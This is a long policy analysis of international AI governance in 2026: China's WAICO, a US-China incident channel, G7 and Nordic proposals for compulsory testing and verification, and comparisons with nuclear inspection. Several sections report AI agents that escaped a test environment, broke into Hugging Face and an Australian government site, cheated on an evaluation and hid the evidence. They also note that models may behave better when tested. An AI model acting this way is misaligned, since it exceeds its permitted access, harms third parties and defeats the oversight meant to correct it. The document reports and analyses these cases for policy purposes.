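
Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The offer of courses is modest, since dividing the places among a hundred countries would give each country ten a year.

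His larger announcement was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore outside the UN, although Guterres attended the ceremony. China thus supports the UN as the centre of AI governance while building an organisation that it hosts and sponsors more than any other country.

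Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. Participants at the Brookings meeting were unimpressed because they saw few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. WAICO was described as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. The point about Africa seems mistaken, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported ten African countries among the founders, more than a third of the total.

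### Would China's plans constrain a frontier developer?

Xi spoke about danger more directly than the signatories in New Delhi had. He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and he asked governments to keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". In *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

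She was cautious about what Xi meant by "controllable". In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so Xi may not share Western researchers' concern that a system might pursue goals of its own. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a small but real change. Lu argued that when Chinese models lagged, officials thought it was enough to regulate applications, but that they have begun to take the models themselves more seriously as these approach the frontier.

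None of this places a duty on developers. Xi's measures are tasks for governments, and he set no threshold, required no tests and gave outside inspectors no role. China's foreign ministry says WAICO aims to promote cooperation and governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A more practical proposal, also voluntary, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which invited organisations around the world that month to pool their methods for evaluating models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, and nothing Xi or the foreign ministry announced would have required the company to test the model first or share the results with anyone.

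Constraints on Chinese developers are more likely to come from Chinese law. Lu described the current requirements on general-purpose models as modest. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, even though Xi reaffirmed China's support for open source. If she is right, China will regulate its frontier developers at home and keep the subject out of its diplomacy, much as Kratsios recommended every country do.

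Both governments also promise developing countries sovereignty, and each accuses the other, with some justification, of wanting to keep those countries dependent. Both are offering their own technology. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese AI systems, and Kratsios openly described his programme as an export programme. Neither government has much reason to attach safety conditions that might drive customers to its rival.

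### What it costs to refuse

There are now so many forums that a government can refuse to cooperate in one and still appear cooperative. If the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit proposed that governments require outside tests of frontier models, an American delegation that refused could point to the declaration it signed in New Delhi, the Évian promise of shared evaluations and its 34 partners on AI opportunity. A Chinese delegation could point to WAICO. A third government that supported the tests would have to decide whether to press two powers that sell it chips and models, knowing that it would still get them if it kept quiet.

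The host also has reason to drop the disputed clause before either the United States or China threatens to leave, because a summit that both skip looks like a failure. Governments would lose more by refusing the clause if there were only one forum and leaving it meant losing something valuable, such as access to other members' test results.

This explains how refusing became easier, but not why the United States wanted to refuse. Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council three months before Pax Silica existed, and the United States had declined to sign in Paris before that. The groupings have not split the world into two camps, though some experts at the Brookings meeting saw a risk that people would come to think of AI governance that way. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence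 Conference* (2026) lists Kazakhstan's president among the guests in Shanghai. Kazakhstan has received offers from both groupings without having to promise anything about frontier AI.

The argument for small groups is that they can act while large ones are still negotiating. The leaders at Évian discussed the suspension of Anthropic's models five days after it happened, with the company's chief executive in the room. The General Assembly had taken eleven months to turn a promise of a scientific panel into a resolution. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, says flexible formats such as Évian have the practical benefit of being more responsive, but warns that they raise serious questions about legitimacy and representation.

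Speed matters for frontier AI because the models change every few months. Rules for developers would also need far fewer participants than an agreement on emissions. If the United States and China alone agreed to require the same tests, those tests would cover most of the world's frontier models. The consent of the other 191 UN members would add legitimacy but not many more developers. However, the G7 and Pax Silica could move quickly partly because they left out China, and WAICO partly because it left out the United States. Pax Silica's participants also agreed on their statement quickly because it committed them to so little.

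A small group that could deal with frontier AI risks would have to include both the United States and China and keep to a narrow subject. Participants at the Brookings meeting suggested two possible subjects: how governments should respond when someone misuses an open-weight model, and how they should report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. Both are specific enough to fit Helberg's idea of a harm worth coordinating on, and neither needs a new organisation. China has an interest in the first because its companies publish many of the strongest open models, but it might also fear that the talks would end in a demand to stop publishing them.

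## September to December 2026: diplomacy after the AI agent incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Participants at the Brookings meeting had recommended narrow subjects like this in July, and break-ins by AI agents over the summer had made this one more pressing.

Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In June, an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Australian breach in New York on 23 September, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as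 systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Anthropic and Google had also disclosed safety incidents.

Governments that had been waiting for evidence before regulating frontier AI now had some. But a break-in does much less harm than a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, so a government could take these cases either as a warning or as a sign that companies can deal with their own mistakes.

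### The panel's brief on agents

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, the day before world leaders began their annual speeches at the General Assembly. The brief was the panel's first on a single subject, and it draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and earlier research. It appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, much sooner than an annual report could have.

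The brief distinguishes such an incident from an ordinary fault. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often reduce such mistakes by making the system more competent. Misalignment means that a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, so greater competence can make matters worse. Testers will probably notice if a clumsy agent tries to cheat on a test, but they may miss cheating by a more capable one. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding that OpenAI's agents pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

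Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present together in a real system that summer.

The panel nevertheless presents the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, not as an example of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, uses "loss of control" for cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. People did halt OpenAI's agents, so the incident would not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The panel argues that stopping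 these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, which may be harder to monitor. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

The most useful finding for diplomats is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. If a Chinese developer, an American one and a French hospital each notice one strange event, they may not realise the events have the same cause. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase usually associated with the Security Council.

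The panel makes no recommendations, in keeping with its mandate. It describes how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage high risks, and leaves the choice to governments. But the co-chairs' distinction between evidence and advice was again hard to maintain. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a repost of a UN News story, reported that the panel had called for this.

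### Whose failure it was

In its press release, the panel draws two lessons from the break-in. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, break safety rules they understand, and hide what they have done.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when the company had failed to supervise its own tests. In their view, talk of loss of control makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and pushes aside legal liability, a remedy with a long record. The criticism is a little unfair, because the panel's brief also lists failures in network isolation, monitoring and response. But the brief's title does support their complaint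 about emphasis.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, agreed with the panel's critics about who was to blame, though the administration he serves wants far less regulation than most of them do. He called the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" and said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He also criticised developers for claiming a 10% risk of catastrophe while lobbying the government for protection from liability, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

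The American view is that a company made a mistake, that American law can hold it responsible, and that the case gives no reason to create an international regulator. Legal liability works fairly well for Hugging Face, which knows who broke into its systems and can ask a rich company to pay for the damage, but less well for a disaster so large that no company could compensate the victims.

Australian officials had no power to supervise OpenAI's agents before one of them reached their files. Supporters of international rules cite such incidents as proof that one country's failures can quickly become another's. But they still have to explain how an international body would have prevented the Australian incident, when OpenAI's own staff were much closer to the agents and did not stop them in time.

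### The Security Council briefing

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial-level briefing on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years. But this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

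France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The argument is strong for deliberate attacks. The Council must find a threat to international peace before it can order action, and a terrorist group that used a model to make a pathogen would surely be one. An agent that escapes a company's test environment is a harder case, because no government or armed group intends an attack. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot also urged states to write rules together within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI.

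Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each of them wanted:

| Speaker | On incidents | On testing and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
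| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; verification |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted more information about incidents to reach people outside the company concerned, including Altman, whose company had caused the incident, and Delangue, whose company had suffered it. Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. He could apply that rule at OpenAI without the Council's permission. A company that asks for common standards may partly want its competitors to face the same costs, but the requests could still be sensible.

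Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. For example, during the attack, Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had made the American models less useful to a victim. Common rules for cyber capabilities will have to address this problem, for instance by giving verified defenders wider access.

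Michael Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said countries should share best practices and build their own expertise, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He also said that at home his government had worked with frontier developers on testing, set up clearinghouses for fixing software flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

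Much of what the briefers wanted would fit within his position, since governments could agree on what an AI incident is, or exchange reports, without creating a regulator. Amodei's verification proposal is harder to reconcile with that position because an outsider would have to check what American companies do.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted equal weight for development and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposite, which they are on whether international governance is desirable, but press accounts do not mention a duty for frontier developers in either country's speech.

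Russia's deputy ambassador agreed with the United States that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. He added that international dialogue had to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. (Two months later, the Second Committee passed Russia's own draft on AI governance on a divided vote.) Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent, and prepare better for accidents.

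The meeting probably ended without an agreed text, since Xinhua's reports mention no resolution or statement and a briefing does not require one. A binding resolution would have had little chance, because the United States and Russia both have a veto and want national governments to make these decisions. According to Roytburg, France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements, but Xinhua names only the four briefers.

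The incidents helped make AI a major subject at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Shortly before the debate, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but the United States and China did not join them. In his speech on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming.

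### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan on 20 September. The next day Bessent announced a formal dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for "constant communications, especially in the event of some kind of an incident". Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system at the White House later that week.

China's account broadly matches this. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing the Ministry of Commerce, reported that the two sides had already held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI. It said they would hold another by the end of November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' existing economic and trade talks, with Bessent and He in charge. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior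 officials who meet often, but also exposes it to trade disputes. When Bessent announced the dialogue, the two sides had not yet said they would extend a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November.

The two governments use different names for the subject. Bessent first spoke of "AI Dialogues". On 22 September Trump asked his government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". By November Bessent was describing a dialogue on superintelligence, while the Chinese ministry had called it an AI dialogue. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a newcomer could easily think the two governments were discussing hypothetical machines rather than the agents that companies already run.

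Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

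The words "before their release" stand out in the speech because the joint texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits contain nothing similar. But Bessent was describing an exchange of practices between governments. If American officials explained how they test a model for biological risks, Chinese and American developers would still be free to skip the test.

In September Bessent had named the dangers he wanted both sides to agree on: uncontrollable agents, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. These are close to the usual list of frontier AI risks. His list does not include attacks by the two governments themselves. Excluding them makes agreement easier, but they are probably what each side fears most from the other.

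### What counts as an incident

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also did not define a serious incident. Before the White House meeting, the two sides had discussed a system for incidents that "rise to a national security level", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Each government could still decide for itself when an incident had reached that threshold.

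The summer's incidents show how much depends on the definition. The Hugging Face break-in involved an American developer and an American victim, so Washington could reasonably have considered it no concern of Beijing's. Yet Chinese developers also train agents, and early warning might have helped them avoid a similar accident. The Australian case is easier to call a matter of national security because it affected a government, but Australia is not part of the channel. The public descriptions include no obligation for either power to warn a third country.

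Near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards rather than incidents, are even harder to get governments to report. Governments have a strong reason to keep them quiet, because reporting one would reveal both a weakness and a capability to a rival.

Officials may not know whether AI was involved. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen* described a series of November outages that affected Microsoft, Apple, banks, flights and government networks. Authorities and companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, but many people suspected AI. If officials wait for proof in such a case, their warning may come too late, but an immediate warning may spread a false alarm.

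A government can also pass on only what it knows. More than three months may have passed between the Australian break-in and Albanese's disclosure, though it is unclear when his government found out. The channel would work much better if developers had to report serious incidents to their own governments within a fixed time. The two governments have not announced this requirement as part of the arrangement.

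Even a loosely defined channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an American intelligence operation and retaliate. A quick call from Washington denying this could prevent retaliation if they believed it, but they would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The full records of agents' actions that Delangue wants companies to share could help prove that nobody ordered the attack, but they would also reveal a good deal to a rival about how the model works.

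### France's proposal to the G7

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, tried to set up something similar among allies. At ministerial meetings in September and October, its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought support for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. G7 leaders had already agreed to share evaluations at Évian in June. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that they had also asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study how frontier models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Le Hénanff's group would have given officials ongoing responsibility for work on the risks of the models themselves.

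The United States would not join a statement with the other six countries. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the others to wait for the results of its assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, cites an anonymous White House official who worried about unnecessary bureaucracy and called the proposal vaguely defined. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models.

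The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. Five of the G7 countries, including the United States, already belong to the network of AI institutes, which works on testing methods. France could reply that the network's published work doesn't cover what went wrong in real use. The complaint about vagueness is less convincing. A month earlier the United States had agreed to a channel with China without publicly defining "incident", and new groups normally work out such details.

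So the United States was willing to exchange warnings with its main rival but not to join its allies in a group that would do much the same and also test models. One possible explanation is that the channel with China addresses the danger of mistaking a runaway AI agent for an act of war, a mistake that is unlikely between allies. Washington may also have worried that a G7 testing group might eventually begin to judge American models, whereas a telephone line between two governments creates no institution that could do so. Both explanations are inferences, as the anonymous official mentioned neither.

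After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, France published a summary in its own name as president. The summary mentions considering closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing incident data and creating a high-level group. A presidency can issue such a summary without every participant's agreement, so the text commits none of them.

The other six G7 members could still exchange incident data among themselves. Without the United States, they would get information from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only if those companies chose to provide it. Le Hénanff said France would keep working on the subject in Europe through its AI safety institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria. France planned to raise the proposal with the G7 again in December.

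### Shenzhen

Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum met in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November. Trump told them that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* both report these remarks.

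He also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. This was a small change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. The two statements are compatible if he meant guardrails that each country sets for itself, but he did not specify.

Xi asked Trump for closer cooperation to prevent risks and keep AI under human control, according to Key4biz, which reported no new agreement on AI rules or advanced chips. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. It is unclear whether Bessent and He held the second session of their AI dialogue in Shenzhen as planned.

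It is also unclear how much of the autumn's diplomacy the incidents led to. Bessent discussed Hugging Face in the same interview where he described the incident line, which suggests a connection, but the two governments were already preparing for a summit and needed things to agree on. The incidents did not persuade Washington to accept common rules. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers, so he could take the break-in seriously and still see no need for an international regulator. Officials might reason the same way after a worse incident if they could again hold a company responsible.

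Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband has promised to put AI at the centre of it. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, India and Russia, so a British proposal for a shared definition of an AI incident would reach governments that France's G7 proposal could not.

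## Proposals for binding rules and a body that verifies them

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on agents, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for compulsory tests of frontier models and an international institution that could help verify the results. The appeal had 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) pointed out. France did not sign either, though it gathered its own coalition seven weeks later.

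### The September Call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It urges governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

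The demand for testing goes well beyond the statements from Paris and New Delhi. A company can test its own models, but only a government can require its rivals to do the same, and the signatories did not promise to pass such a law. "Pre-deployment" testing also may not prevent harm during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still training and testing them, so a developer could meet this demand in full and still cause the same kind of incident.

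Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explained that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. It also does not propose a slowdown, which several AI executives had just requested, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The mild wording probably made the Call easier to sign, including for Kazakhstan, which had already joined both the American and the Chinese groupings.

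When an interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he more or less accepted the doubt implied by the question, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means it had, since a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Aguirre (2026), in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions.

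The former cabinet minister Darren Jones called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and urged the government to join them. He suggested that it had stayed out partly to protect the AI Security Institute's special access to American models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and said his G20 plans would bring in initiatives like Norway's, according to Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. India's reasons are less clear. The Tribune thinks India preferred to keep its options open, having long argued that governance must not make the gap permanent between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

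### What verification would require

If states agreed to require adequate safeguards before a developer releases a model that can break into an ordinary company's network without human help, an international body would have to check whether developers in each country had complied.

The states first need a threshold that determines which developers the rule covers. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training is the easiest to check. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Officials can estimate a model's training computation from outside with simple arithmetic. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days.

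Computation is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. A threshold for capability, such as success at breaking into test networks, tracks danger better, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. A workable rule would probably use computation to decide which developers must submit to tests and capability to decide what they may release. Each government would want the thresholds set where they least harm its own developers. The Tribune urges India to help define "capability threshold" before the United States and China settle its meaning between themselves.

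The developer then has to declare the model, preferably before training starts, so that the declaration covers dangerous tests as well as the eventual product. The developer would state how much computing power it plans to use, and where. Inspectors can check an honest declaration fairly easily, but they also have to find undeclared models, which would require sources such as chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and reports from employees. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Military and intelligence agencies would also want exemptions, which a government could use to hide a model.

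Evaluators need more than the public version of a model, which they can only test with its safeguards on. To learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, they need a version without safeguards and enough time to build tools around it. Companies have good reason to worry about giving this access, because a dishonest inspector could carry the weights of a very expensive model out on portable drives.

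The evaluators could reduce this danger by running their tests on the developer's premises, but they would still need to confirm that they were testing the right model. The developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file of model weights and changes if anyone alters the file. This would prove that the tested file matches the declared one, but proving that the company's data centres later run only that file would require checks on the machines themselves. The political problem is simpler, since neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories.

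The test also has to produce a result that other governments accept. A model that succeeds in 3% of its attempts to break into a test network will probably not get in if the evaluator allows one attempt. If the evaluator allows 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Both evaluators would have measured the model correctly, so governments have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the budget before they know whose company will fail the test. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use.

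There is some progress on shared methods besides the network of institutes. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two countries' ministers committed to "explore" sharing best practice in testing, but neither country promised to accept the other's results.

Finally, a failed test must have a consequence. The September signatories want their institution to "convene states". Governments could go further by delaying the release, closing their markets to the developer or cutting off its supply of chips. If the Security Council had to approve these measures, the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies. National governments can already act against developers, as Washington did when it made Anthropic shut down two models in June, but they do so for their own purposes.

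A company that follows the rules also needs to know that its competitors are following them. In a July letter, employees of AI companies called for tools that could verify a slowdown and "hold every company to the same rules at the same time", as Fortune (2026) described it.

### The comparison with the nuclear agency

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Ed Davey, the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, also wanted an agency modelled on the IAEA and a treaty to pause superintelligent AI. In 2024, the UN's Advisory Body had considered such an agency premature.

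The IAEA, founded in 1957, mainly keeps accounts of nuclear material. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where they keep it. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the records. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for one bomb. If the figures do not match and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the case to the Security Council.

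These inspections are meant to catch governments that divert material to weapons. Preventing reactor accidents remains mostly the job of national regulators, with advice and peer review from the IAEA. The distinction matters for AI because the incidents of 2026 were closer to accidents. An exact copy of the nuclear system would send international inspectors to look for weapons work but leave each country to supervise its own agents, which is roughly what Kratsios wants.

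Governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology, and partly for assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit how many other countries had nuclear weapons, so they pressed their allies to accept inspections. But neither superpower opened its own weapons programme to inspection. Under the proposals for AI, Norway and Kenya would instead be asking the two leading powers to accept inspection first.

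The arms control treaties between the superpowers may be a better model. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched missiles being destroyed. Fortune reports that some experts favour a similar deal for AI, with verification and limits on both sides. Such a deal would need only two signatories at first, but inspectors would find whatever it limited much harder to count than missiles.

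| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, skilled staff, electricity |
| Cost of a second copy | More fissile material | Almost nothing |
| Who controls it | Mostly governments and licensed utilities | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian and military versions | Enrichment level helps to tell them apart | Often the same model |
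| Pace of change | Old designs remain dangerous for decades | New models every few months |

The ease of copying a model is the most serious of these differences. An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing knows how much to look for, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Commercial secrecy is also a problem, because someone inspecting an AI company might learn a training method worth more to a competitor than the test result is to the public. The nuclear agency also had time to learn. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and it took until 1997 to agree on a protocol giving them wider access. Six years would be a very long delay for frontier AI.

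Supporters of the comparison reply that computing hardware could play the role of fissile material because chips, unlike software, are hard to copy. Frontier training takes many thousands of chips, in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and the UN panel found that single companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. An agency could record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country that cheated would need new supplies.

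This addresses undeclared training well but does little about copying. A group with a stolen or published copy of a model needs far less hardware to run it than the developer needed to train it. As training becomes more efficient, the agency would also have to watch ever smaller clusters, eventually including those at universities and ordinary businesses. Supporters can reply that controlling the largest clusters for even a few years would give developers and governments time to improve safeguards. But they also have to persuade countries that already resent restrictions on chips. A register run by Washington would look like export control to those countries, so they would probably want a share in running it and a guarantee that they could buy chips if they complied.

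### A weak treaty and a stalled one

A binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none appears to have done so in the first year.

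The convention also has generous exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems that are not yet available is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must address the risks from private companies, but they can either apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Parties report to one another, and no inspectors visit developers.

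A developer whose agents escaped during a test might therefore fall under the convention in one country but not in another, depending on how each government reads the exemption for research. The convention may still be useful in court cases about discrimination or surveillance, which are closer to its purpose. On frontier AI, it suggests that governments can adopt a legally binding treaty that leaves out the activities that would be hardest to regulate.

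The talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has protocols against blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, as Goldberg explains. Governments there have discussed weapons that select their own targets since 2014, and they decide by consensus. In December 2021 many of them wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and India opposed this, so the meeting agreed only to keep talking. Goldberg and Renata Dwan discussed another setback to the treaty in 2026.

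Supporters have tried to get round the consensus rule by going to the General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia against, to hold consultations in New York. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but they can ignore the result. The weapons talks are an imperfect guide to frontier AI, since armies guard their weapons more closely than companies guard commercial software. But largely the same countries would have to give up the most in both.

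### Universal, coalition or narrow agreements

According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI governance now proceeds at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes open to all states. Each could in principle lead to binding rules.

A universal treaty would prevent developers from avoiding the rules by moving to another country, and would give a say to the many states that bear the risks without building the models. Guterres welcomed the idea of an institution that enables verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The best objection is that the United States totally rejects global control of AI, so the treaty would either not cover the most important developers or contain only terms the United States could accept.

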